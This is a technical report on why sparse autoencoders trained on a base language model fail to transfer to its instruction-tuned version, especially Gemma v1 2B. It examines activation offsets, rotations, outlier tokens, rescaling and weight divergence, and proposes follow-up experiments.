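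By the same arithmetic, 200 newly opened latents would return only a tenth of the shift, so random directions don't explain why the Gemma base SAE overshoots with so few latents active. But real dictionaries contain groups of latents with similar directions, whose contributions add up to much more. Suppose 50 closed latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the shift, and the shift is long enough that their thresholds hardly matter. Each latent's activation rises by half the shift's length, and its column has a component of 0.5 along the shift, so each latent returns a quarter of the shift. Together they return 12.5 times the shift. On the base model, thresholds keep all but a few latents in such a group closed.

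Even mild fine-tuning changes the latents much more than the activations. In the Gemma 3 experiment, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also compared the latent activations of an SAE with 262,144 latents. At layer 22, their cosine similarity fell to 0.557, while that of the model's activations was still 0.960. Part of this gap comes from using cosine similarity. If all the activations at a layer share a large common component, any two of them will have a high cosine similarity, and the SAE removes much of that component by subtracting `b_dec`. The rest is consistent with small shifts pushing latents across their thresholds, as described above. However, latents can change without making the reconstruction worse, and the paper doesn't report reconstruction error.

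The set of active latents also matters when researchers compare SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) transferred attribution graphs, which describe how latents influence one another, between training runs with different random seeds. The transferred graphs reproduced 85% of the reference graph's squared norm when the target's active latents were not taken into account, and 47% when they were.

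### Offsets, familiar directions and new directions

Apart from changes in length, it helps to sort shifts by the simplest correction that would undo them.

A constant offset moves every activation by the same vector c. This adds a fixed amount to each latent's input, the dot product of c with the latent's encoder direction, which has the same effect as changing the latent's threshold. Some latents may become active on nearly every token. Adding c to `b_dec` corrects this by cancelling the offset in the encoder and restoring it in the output. Averaging the difference between the two models' activations on some text gives an estimate of c.

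Narrow fine-tuning does leave offsets. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They averaged the activation shift over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to the offsets identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 exchanges but no offsets.

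Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, and broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace. This makes a constant offset a less likely cause of failed transfer between base and chat models, but doesn't rule it out, because Minder and colleagues' method tests whether an offset has a recognisable meaning, and an SAE can fail on a large offset that has no such meaning. They also noticed that swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B was disruptive along almost any direction, which they attributed to a large divergence between the two models.

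In the mildest kind of shift, activations move along directions the SAE already represents, because the fine-tuned model uses the base model's features more or less strongly, or on different tokens. The SAE can still reconstruct much of this change. A previously inactive latent that activates because its feature is now present is working correctly.

A feature that the base model lacked is harder to reconstruct because the autoencoder has no latent for it. Most of the feature becomes reconstruction error until further training adds one. The feature may also activate unrelated latents, because a dictionary with 16 times as many latents as dimensions has some encoder directions that partly align with almost any new direction.

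Real shifts mix these forms, and the mixture can vary with depth. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* subtracted the average shift and looked for the directions that explained the remaining variation. At layer 7, a single direction explained 68 to 89% of it, depending on the task. At layer 22, among the directions that flipped unusually many latents, the largest explained 17 to 33%. A few tokens with very long shifts could dominate the layer 7 figures, because the method weights each token by the squared length of its shift.

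### Rotations and models trained from different seeds

A rotation can break an SAE completely without changing what the model does. Suppose we rotate every residual stream vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. To compensate, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose of R on the right. Each layer then computes exactly what it did before:

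`(W_read Rᵀ)(R x) = W_read x`

Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so it doesn't interfere with normalisation. The only complication is that normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation mixes the coordinates. We can avoid this by first folding the gains into the matrices that follow them.

The rotated model gives identical outputs, but its weights are far from the original's. For a random R, each rotated matrix differs from the original by about √2 times the original's norm, as much as an unrelated matrix of the same norm would. An SAE trained on the original model would fail on the rotated one because its encoder directions would no longer match the directions of the features. Shuffling the hidden units of each MLP also changes the weights a lot, but it leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the SAE would work as well as it did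 on the original.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether such a rotation relates models trained from different random seeds. He used small two-layer transformers that track nested brackets, and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. He trained an SAE on one seed's activations, ran it on another's, and then fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations on one batch of text.

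| Comparison | Explained variance without rotation | After one fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models, independent seeds | −153% to −58% | 96.5% to 98.7% |
| Pythia-70m, independent seeds | −211% to 75%, depending on the layer | 85% to 99% |
| Pythia-70m, early and final checkpoints of one run | −86% | 73% |

In another set of bracket models, which shared their input and output weights, the rotation brought explained variance to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own seed. The abstract gives this figure without limiting it to the small models, but the recovery was less complete on Pythia.

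The experiment shows that negative explained variance can come from a change of basis that a single matrix corrects, but it is weaker evidence that the models share features. When McCann fed the SAEs of the bracket models random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, they still explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance. A rotation could therefore score well by matching the overall spread of the activations, even if individual features didn't correspond. After rotation on Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two models was only 0.25 to 0.44. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a simple case of this, that one can rotate the latents of a linear autoencoder among themselves without changing any reconstruction.

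Another result doesn't fit the rotation account well. When McCann trained separate SAEs on each Pythia seed, their decoder directions matched closely, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 at the middle layers. He concludes that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But rotating the residual stream should rotate both the encoder and decoder directions, so a random rotation should make the decoders look unrelated.

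Rotation is also less plausible after fine-tuning than between separate seeds. Two seeds start from unrelated weights, and nothing in their training favours a common basis, whereas a chat model starts from its base model's weights. A pure rotation doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along it and plain gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way. They can still drift that way under Adam, which treats each coordinate separately, or over a long training run in which the features themselves change. The two checkpoints in the table are 140,000 steps apart, nearly the whole of pre-training, and the rotation between them was about half as far from the identity as a random one. McCann suggests that base and chat models usually differ by a small rotation, but he didn't measure any such pair.

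### Learned maps between models

Offsets and rotations are both special cases of an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix P and adds a constant b. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between the residual streams of models of different sizes. They learned one map in each direction by minimising squared error on paired activations, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. To use an SAE from model A on model B, they convert B's activation into A's space, apply the SAE and convert the result back:

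`x̂ = T_to_B( SAE_A( T_to_A(x) ) )`

Both maps are affine, so folding them into the SAE gives an ordinary SAE for model B. The new encoder matrix is `W_enc P_to_A`, the new decoder matrix is `P_to_B W_dec`, and the biases absorb the constant terms.

Chen and colleagues converted SAEs from Gemma 2 2B for use on Gemma 2 9B. Without further training, the converted SAEs left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the smaller model's residual stream has fewer dimensions and the converted SAEs can't represent anything outside them. A base model and its chat version have the same width, so this limit doesn't apply to them. On a pair of Pythia models, training from a converted SAE reached high levels of explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation, even counting the computation for the maps, than training from scratch.

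Fitting progressively more flexible maps between the activations of a base and chat model would help identify how they shifted. If subtracting an offset restores the SAE's reconstruction, the shift was mostly an offset. If a rotation is needed, the basis has rotated. If even a general affine map fails on new text, the chat model's activations contain something that can't be predicted linearly from the base model's.

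The choice of text matters for that test. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used linear maps to transfer single directions, rather than whole SAEs, between 110 ordered pairs of instruction-tuned models. For a direction that makes a model refuse requests, the transferred version had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, 102% when 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were added, and 2% when the map was fitted only on school mathematics problems. Between base and instruct models, maps fitted with relevant prompts recovered 93 to 101% of the effect for two other kinds of direction, and 61 to 92% on a harder set of science questions. A linear map is reliable only for directions that its fitting data cover, so a map fitted on web pages could repair an SAE on web pages but not on conversations.

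## Activation norms and outlier tokens

Instruction tuning could also make an SAE fail by changing activation norms. A few tokens in a sequence have activations with far larger norms than the rest, and an SAE can fail badly on these while handling the others well. Fine-tuning could also increase the norms of ordinary tokens' activations beyond the range the SAE was trained on. The July 2024 data allow a partial test of both ideas on Gemma v1 2B.

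### Why a few tokens have very large activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates in the residual stream take values thousands of times larger than the median. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2, so one such coordinate is enough to make the whole vector an outlier.

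Massive values appear in the same few coordinates regardless of the text, and on only a few kinds of token. In every model these include the first token of the sequence. Some models add the first full stop or newline, and others, including Mistral 7B, add further delimiters and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The values hardly vary. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive values to zero at one layer, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing the values with their averages had no effect. They conclude that the model uses these values as fixed biases.

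The biases work through attention. After the layer where massive values appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which researchers call attention sinks, and each sink adds nearly the same vector to every later position. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token usually takes this role because it is the only one that every later position can attend to. In many models it is BOS, the special token marking the beginning of the text. They also trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learnable key and value in each attention head, which gave it an explicit place for such a bias, and it developed no massive activations.

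*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the outliers emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that sink tokens in the middle of a sequence point in nearly the same direction as BOS. Rotating an ordinary token towards BOS gave it massive activations, and rotating sink tokens away from BOS removed theirs.

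Models vary widely in how much they depend on their outliers, even within one family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on many models with BOS included. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.40 to about 10²⁴ in Gemma 7B and from 8.05 to 102 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma 2 9B. The paper found no clear indicator of which models would degrade.

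### What instruction tuning does to the outliers

Instruction tuning seems to have little effect on outlier tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compared base and chat models and found that tuning had an insignificant effect on attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found massive activations on the same kinds of token in Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

The July researchers counted outliers in their six models, using the same 100,000 tokens as their transfer tests. They first scaled each model's activations as in SAE training, then set an outlier threshold for each pair.

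| Model | Norm threshold | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 | 0.049% | All BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 | 0.169% | 29% BOS, 71% others in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 300 | 0.189% | All BOS |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 300 | 0.189% | All BOS |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 0.187% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 200 | 0.219% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

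The thresholds are not equally strict across models, at about 1.6 times the target average norm for Qwen, 3.1 times for Mistral and 6.6 times for Gemma.

Multiplying the last two columns shows that BOS outliers make up 0.049% of all tokens in both Qwen models and about 0.12% in both Mistral models, so tuning did not change their number. The Qwen chat model has additional outliers near the start of the text, and the share of newline outliers in Mistral roughly doubled. Some of these tokens may have been just under the threshold before tuning.

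*House of Cards* (2024) offers a possible reason for Mistral's newline outliers. The first delimiter has massive activations when it comes before BOS, but not when BOS starts the sequence. BOS has them in both cases. Newline outliers would therefore appear if some of the July test sequences did not begin with BOS.

### How much a few tokens weigh in the averages

The July study removed outliers from most of its tests, but it also reports results with them included for Mistral and Qwen. All rows below are for SAEs run on the chat model with text from the Pile.

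| Chat model | SAE | Outliers | L0 | Explained variance | Mean squared error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base | Removed | 126 | 60.9% | 1,327 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | Included | 170 | 32.2% | 724,350 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Base, trained further | Included | 86 | 65.4% | 1,189 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | Included | 101 | 69.4% | 1,054 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Removed | 18 | 59.2% | 344 | 0.24 |
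| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Included | 46 | −160.2% | 67,934 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, trained further | Included | 28 | 74.2% | 215 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | Included | 28 | 76.2% | 198 | 0.43 |

In Mistral, including the outliers, which are 0.2% of tokens, multiplies the mean squared error by more than 500. If the squared error on ordinary tokens still averages 1,327, it must average about 330 million on outliers, so the error vector for a typical outlier is around 500 times as long as for an ordinary token. In Qwen, including the outliers lowers explained variance from 59.2% to −160.2%.

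The same arithmetic applied to L0 gives about 20,000 active latents (15% of the dictionary) on each Mistral outlier and about 17,000 (half the dictionary) on each Qwen outlier. The base SAE overshoots on these tokens, much as the Gemma SAEs do on ordinary text.

Even a small relative change to an outlier activation is large in absolute terms, because the vector is so long. Suppose the BOS activation is 50 times as long as an average activation and tuning rotates it by 3 degrees. The shift is then about 2.6 times the length of an average activation. Training on the base model kept most latents inactive on a single, almost constant BOS vector, and it included no shifts of that size.

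### Repairing the SAE with further training

Both chat SAEs in the table handle their own model's outliers well, so the architecture can handle them. The July researchers repaired the base SAEs by training them further on the chat model's activations, including the outliers, using 5 million tokens for Mistral and 2.5 million for Qwen. For Mistral, they kept the original learning rate, raising it gradually over the first 5% of training and reducing it to zero over the last 20%. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256. This was their first attempt, and they did not tune the settings.

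The repaired SAEs come close to those trained on the chat models from scratch. Explained variance rises from 32.2% to 65.4% on Mistral, where the chat SAE reaches 69.4%, and from −160.2% to 74.2% on Qwen, where the chat SAE reaches 76.2%. Both repaired SAEs also score better than the unrepaired base SAEs do with outliers removed, so the extra training improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens as well.

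This was not tried on Gemma v1 2B. The test would be informative, because a Gemma SAE that recovered after a few million tokens would suggest that most of its dictionary was still useful on the chat model.

They also did not check whether the repaired latents were as interpretable as those of a chat SAE, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that they were. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but decoders from different random seeds kept growing more similar for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoders from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

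Further training of an SAE also makes it harder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because retraining moves the SAE's latents even if the model has not changed. An anonymous 2026 paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, measures this effect, and its data and code are public as *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*. It examines fitting an SAE at each fine-tuning checkpoint, starting each time from the previous checkpoint's SAE. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses this kind of sequence to follow features through training, on the grounds that activations change gradually.

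The control, called a null step, retrains the base SAE with the same recipe on activations from the frozen base model, so any drift must come from retraining. At layer 18 of a small model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the null step accounts for 95.1% of the drift in one type of SAE, or 91.3% after adjusting for dead latents. The control is limited because the SAE training was repeated with several seeds but the model's fine-tuning was not, and because layer 23 was excluded after none of the SAEs reconstructed its activations acceptably.

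A repaired SAE is therefore suitable for studying the chat model, but differences between its latents and those of the original SAE are not evidence of what instruction tuning changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* avoids this problem by keeping its SAE frozen.

### Outlier tokens did not cause the Gemma failure

Outliers do not appear to explain the failure on Gemma v1 2B, because the SAEs failed even in tests that removed them. Removing outliers does repair transfer for Mistral and Qwen. The base and chat Gemma models also have the same share of outliers to four significant figures (0.001892), so tuning did not turn any new tokens into outliers by this definition.

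Gemma's threshold was high enough that a token with five times the average norm would have stayed in the test, which leaves a small gap in this argument. The second study makes it unlikely that a few such tokens caused the entire failure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues removed tokens with norms above 290, or 0.24% of the total, and the reconstruction still failed. The shift they measured also affected ordinary tokens throughout the text.

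### How widely ordinary activations spread

The published tables don't give the norms of ordinary tokens, but they allow an estimate of how widely the activations spread. Rearranging the definition of explained variance gives:

`variance ≈ mean squared error / (1 − explained variance)`

For the Gemma base SAE on its own model, this is 80 / 0.224, or about 357. The calculation is original to this report and uses only the rows where an SAE runs on the model it was trained on, with outliers removed.

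| Pair | Implied variance, base | Implied variance, chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3,179 | 3,422 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 719 | 828 | 1.15 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 357 | 1,445 | 4.05 |

Gemma is the clear exception. Its implied variance is about four times as high after tuning, so its activations lie about twice as far from their average. If the two models' figures are in the same units, the base SAE receives inputs with about twice the spread of its training data.

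The estimate is approximate because the SAELens library has averaged the error ratio token by token. The July results suggest that this method was used. With outliers included, the two unmodified SAEs in the Mistral rows run on the same activations, so the formula should give the same variance for both if the calculation used a single overall variance. It gives 3,444 for the chat SAE and over a million for the base SAE.

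With per-token averaging, the formula returns an average of the tokens' squared distances from the mean, weighted toward tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. The weighting matters little when the SAE reconstructs all tokens about equally well. For Mistral and Qwen, the rows with swapped SAEs give the same variances to within 2%. For Gemma, they give 321 for the base model and 2,535 for the chat model, a ratio of nearly 8. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

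Scaling is a greater difficulty. The SAELens guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, describes an option that normalises activations by their expected average before they enter the SAE. According to the SAELens changelog, an update made the trainer fold the estimated scaling factor into the SAE after training, as Lieberum and colleagues do. The July report describes scaled norms for its outlier counts but doesn't specify the scaling constant for the SAE swap.

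There are two main possibilities:

- If the researchers applied one constant to both Gemma models, or none, the ratio of 4 reflects a real difference in spread, and the base SAE received the wider inputs directly.
- If they scaled each model separately, both have the same average norm by construction. The ratio then means that the base model's activations share a larger common component and differ less from token to token. A uniform change in length could not have caused the failure, because the scaling would have removed it.

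Outlier tokens could still have an indirect effect in the second case, because they count towards the average norm that sets the constant. BOS makes up 0.189% of the tokens, so it would account for half of that average if its activation norm were about 530 times that of an ordinary token. A change in the BOS norm alone would then noticeably rescale the activations of every other token.

### What doubling the input does

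Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except double every activation. Write w for one latent's encoder direction and b for its encoder bias. The latent's value before the ReLU changes as follows:

`w·(2x − b_dec) + b = 2 [w·(x − b_dec) + b] + (w·b_dec − b)`

Without biases, the last bracket would be zero and everything would double, so explained variance would stay the same. The biases prevent this because they don't grow with the input.

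If `b_dec` is zero and b is −1, a latent is active when its match with the input exceeds 1. A latent with a match of 3 has an activation of 2. When the input doubles, its match becomes 6 and its activation becomes 5 instead of the correct 4. Another latent, with a match of 0.6, was inactive but now has an activation of 0.2. The reconstruction overshoots because active latents respond too strongly and latents whose match was between half their threshold and the threshold become active.

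Doubling the activations also adds an offset if `b_dec` is not zero. The encoder still subtracts the old centre, `b_dec`, although the centre has doubled, so each latent's input gains an extra `w·b_dec`, where `w` is that latent's encoder weight vector. This offset could activate many latents in a model whose mean activation is large compared with the spread around it.

Doubling therefore correctly predicts the direction of the base SAE's failure on the chat model, where L0 rises to 219. But the example's overshoot of a quarter on each active latent is far too small to produce −1,499%, so most of the error would have to come from the offset or from newly activated latents.

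The opposite swap, running the chat SAE on the base model, is harder to explain. If chat activations are twice as long, the SAE receives inputs at half their usual length. With `b_dec` at zero, halving the input can close latents but cannot open them. The match of 3 becomes 1.5, and the activation falls from 2 to 0.5. We would expect fewer active latents than usual and a reconstruction that is too short, but thousands of latents open, and the overshoot is by far the worst of all the runs. A long `b_dec` could open some latents even when the input shrinks, but simple rescaling does not explain why the failure is worse in this direction.

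A TopK SAE would be less sensitive to a change in activation norm because the number of active latents is fixed, so doubling the input cannot activate thousands more. Without biases, doubling the input leaves the ranking of latents unchanged and exactly doubles the output. With a non-zero `b_dec`, it can change which latents rank highest. Some TopK recipes also scale every input to the same norm before encoding, which removes any effect of the original norm.

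TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents at each token, but BatchTopK, a later variant, fixes only the average number over a batch. SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a fixed threshold and pass its value through unchanged above it. Ignoring biases, doubling the input then activates every latent whose value was between half its threshold and the threshold. Each newly active latent starts at its threshold value or more, whereas a ReLU latent starts near zero.

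### What rescaling cannot explain

Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so multiplying an activation by a positive number leaves its cosine with the original at 1, even if the number differs from token to token. Kutsyk and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.669 between Gemma v1 2B and its Python fine-tune, so rescaling alone cannot explain the difference between those models.

With a cosine of 0.669, even the best rescaling leaves a gap about 74% as long as the base activation (the square root of 1 − 0.669²). A constant offset would also lower the cosine, so the figure doesn't identify the kind of change. It also includes the effect of the code training, and the July researchers published no cosine for the instruct model alone.

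Joseph Bloom's public SAE for the Gemma base model would allow a direct test on the instruct model. One could multiply the instruct model's activations by the single constant that maximizes explained variance, then measure how much of the transfer failure remains.

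## Whether weight divergence caused the Gemma failure

The weights must, in a trivial sense, be responsible for the failure on Gemma v1 2B, because the July researchers ran the same SAEs on the same text in two models with the same architecture, so only the weights could make the activations differ. The researchers go further and attribute the failure to an unusually large difference in the weights. If that is right, the SAEs would have transferred had instruction tuning changed Gemma's weights by a normal amount, and SAEs should also fail to transfer between other pairs of models whose weights differ as much.

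### What Lieberum found

Tom Lieberum, *Gemma Scope*'s first author, compared the base and chat weights of Gemma v1 2B and shared the result with the July researchers, who report that the difference is "unusually large compared to other fine-tuned models" and that this explains the failed transfer. Their evidence is a plot, and the text around it gives no figures and doesn't name the measure, the matrices or the models in the comparison.

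It appears in the acknowledgements as a result about weight norms. Lieberum may have taken the norm of the difference between the two models' weights, which is the distance between them, or he may have compared the norms of each model's weights. The second method would miss any change that keeps the norm the same, such as a rotation.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compares the unembedding matrix of the Python fine-tune of Gemma's chat model with the base model's. This matrix turns the final residual stream vector into a score for each token. The ratio of the two matrices' norms was 1.117, which Kutsyk and colleagues took as a sign that the matrix had not changed much.

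A ratio of norms only sets a lower limit on the distance, though. Suppose the fine-tuned matrix is the longer one. If training simply stretched the original matrix, the two lie 0.117 of the base norm apart. If the change was at right angles to the original weights, the distance is much larger:

`√(1.117² − 1) ≈ 0.50`

In Gemma, this matrix also affects the SAE's input. *Gemma* (2024), Google's technical report on the first Gemma models, says the input and output share one embedding matrix, so any change to it changes the vector with which each token enters the residual stream. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found the leading directions of the output matrix virtually identical in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, between which SAEs do transfer.

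### How far instruction tuning usually moves weights

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the weights in eight pairs of base and instruct models. For each weight tensor in a layer, he divided the norm of the difference by the norm of the base weights, then averaged the results across the layer's tensors.

| Pair | Mean relative distance | Range across layers |
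|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

The largest distance is 26 times the smallest, so a pair's distance has to be well above 0.16 to count as unusually large. Weights tend to move further in small models and in models that had heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wang warns that architecture and data vary along with these factors. Still, Gemma v1 2B is small and had this kind of training, so we'd expect its distance to be in the upper part of the range anyway.

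*DOCS* (2025) used a different similarity index on Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and also found that the base and instruct versions were highly similar, with scores above 0.7 for every matrix.

Models that go through a second round of pre-training end up much further from their base models. Wang compared four code and mathematics models with their Qwen2.5 base models and found cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.75 between the weights, compared with more than 0.99 for instruct versions. He gives distances of 0.30 to 0.47 for three of these models and 0.83 for the fourth, but the three lower figures are probably on a different scale. Two matrices of equal norm with a cosine of 0.704 are 0.77 of that norm apart, but his table gives 0.358 for that cosine. Dividing the distance by the sum of both norms, rather than by one norm, would roughly halve it. On the scale of the table above, all four models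 probably lie between 0.6 and 1.

The closest thing to a published figure for Gemma v1 is Wang's remark that the distance between base and instruct versions shrank by an order of magnitude from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. If he means the 2B models, the distance for Gemma v1 2B would be about 0.5, three times the largest in the table and close to the range for continued pre-training. This only weakly supports Lieberum's finding, because Wang gives neither an exact distance nor a model size.

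The same remark applies to Mistral, where the instruct version of v0.1 would be at a distance of about 0.06. The July researchers don't give a version number for their Mistral models, but either way, that pair would be well below Gemma v1's estimated distance.

### From a large difference to a failed SAE

Even if the total distance is unusually large, some of it can't matter. The July SAEs read the residual stream just before layer 9, counting from zero, and Gemma v1 2B has 18 layers, so changes in the last nine layers don't affect the SAE's input. By the parameter counts in *Gemma*, the shared embedding and the first nine layers hold about 60% of the weights. A plot for the whole model could therefore look alarming because of changes that don't reach the SAE. Layers do differ in how far their weights move, and Wang found that in Gemma 2 2B a layer's depth predicted this distance better than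 the size of its gradients did.

Weights can also change a lot without changing the activations, as the earlier example of shuffled hidden units showed. Wang measured this on one MLP in the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model. Shuffling its 8,960 hidden units lowered the cosine similarity between its weights and the instruct model's from about 1.000 to 0.002. In another test, he rescaled the normalisation gains and compensated in the next matrices, which increased his distance measure by a factor of 7 to 23. Neither change would affect an SAE on the residual stream, though fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle hidden units.

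Kutsyk and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.669 at layer 6, which shows that Gemma's activations shifted and that some of the divergence lies early in the model. The code training may account for part of this divergence. Repeating the measurement on the instruct model alone would show whether it does, and would not require an SAE.

The comparison between models is the weakest step in the argument. The July study has three pairs of base and chat models, and transfer failed in one. A property unrelated to transfer would have a one-in-three chance of being most extreme in that pair, and Gemma v1 2B differs from the other two models in many ways, including its 256,000-token vocabulary and the single set of keys and values shared by all eight attention heads. A different researcher also trained its SAEs, but that is unlikely to be the cause because Joseph Bloom's independent SAE failed too.

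Gemma 2 2B narrows the possible causes. It comes from the same developer as Gemma v1 and has much in common with it, but its base and chat weights are a typical distance apart, and SAEs transfer between the two models. The weight explanation predicts this result. We would also see it if some other feature of Gemma v1's instruction tuning, such as a change to one particular layer, caused both the transfer failure and part of the weight divergence.

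### The failure is worse in one direction

The distance between the base and chat weights is the same in both directions. The activation shift at each token also has the same length in both directions, because going from base to chat adds a vector d and going back subtracts it. Yet the mean squared error is 21 times as large when the chat SAE runs on the base model as when the base SAE runs on the chat model.

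The gap is even wider when each error is compared with that of the model's own SAE. The chat SAE's error on the base model is about 10,700 times the base SAE's, while the base SAE's error on the chat model is 134 times the chat SAE's.

Mistral and Qwen show only mild asymmetries, in opposite directions. For Mistral, the error is 1,502 for the chat SAE on the base model and 1,327 for the base SAE on the chat model. For Qwen, the corresponding errors are 217 and 344.

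The asymmetry in Gemma must therefore come largely from the SAEs, whose encoder directions and thresholds respond differently to the same shift. Different scaling constants could account for part of the asymmetry. Weight divergence could still be the underlying cause, but a measure of weight distance can at best predict that both swaps will fail, not which will fail worse.

One SAE per model is not enough to tell whether the asymmetry comes from the two Gemma models or from these two training runs. Training three or four SAEs on each model from different random seeds would answer this. If the chat SAEs all fail far worse than the base SAEs, the cause is how the models' activations are arranged, but if the results are scattered, the asymmetry was mostly due to chance.

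### The guess that Google distilled the two models separately

A self-described former Google employee commented on the post by Kutsyk and colleagues with another explanation for why the checkpoints differ. The commenter's "informed guess" was that Google had distilled Gemma 2B from a larger model, probably a Gemini, by training it to imitate that model, and that the two Gemma models in the post came from separate distillations with different teacher models and data.

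If the two Gemma models were distilled separately, the chat model is not a fine-tuned version of the base model, and we can learn little from its failure about what fine-tuning does to SAEs. Weight divergence could still be the cause, because separately distilled models would also have very different weights. But the July study would have compared two ordinary fine-tunes with a different kind of model.

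The commenter thought the two models must have shared something at the start, because the average cosine between their activations was 0.67, and it would be near zero for unrelated models. They might have started from the same weak 2B model, or at least from the same token embeddings.

A co-author of the post replied that the Python model was just a fine-tune of the instruct model, probably with few update steps. Any separate distillation would therefore have to be between the base model and Google's own instruct model. The co-author expected the guess to apply to that pair too, since the July SAEs had already failed on it.

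*Gemma* describes a different training history, in which Google pre-trained the 2B model on 3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it in two stages. The first was supervised training on human-written and synthetic prompt-response pairs. The second was reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human preferences, using what the report calls a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm". The section on instruction tuning doesn't mention distillation from a teacher.

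Google's description should count for more than an informed guess. But the report doesn't include learning rates, step counts, or an explanation of the new algorithm, so a long or aggressive run of ordinary fine-tuning could have produced the large distance by itself.

The public weights would allow a partial test. Two models trained from different random starts have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so the cosine between their MLP weights should be close to zero, as it was after Wang's shuffle, and the relative distance should be about 1.41. For matrices of equal norm, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, so if Wang's remark is roughly right, the two Gemma models did not start independently. They could still have started from the same weights and been distilled separately.

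### Experiments that would separate the causes

Nobody seems to have published results for any of the following experiments on Gemma v1 2B. They need only public weights and an SAE like Bloom's, except for one that also needs some new fine-tuning.

**Interpolating the weights (untried).** Build a series of models between the two checkpoints and run the base SAE on each:

`W(α) = W_base + α (W_chat − W_base)`

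The distance from the base model is proportional to α. If the full distance is about 0.5, the model at α = 0.1 is as far from its base as Gemma 2 2B's chat version is from its own. If the size of the change determines whether the SAE transfers, the SAE should still work at α = 0.1 and fail at some larger α. If it already fails at α = 0.1, the cause is the direction of the change. One could also run the reverse test by raising α above 1 for Gemma 2 2B until its distance reaches 0.5. An SAE failure there would strongly support the July explanation, provided the model still predicts text reasonably well.

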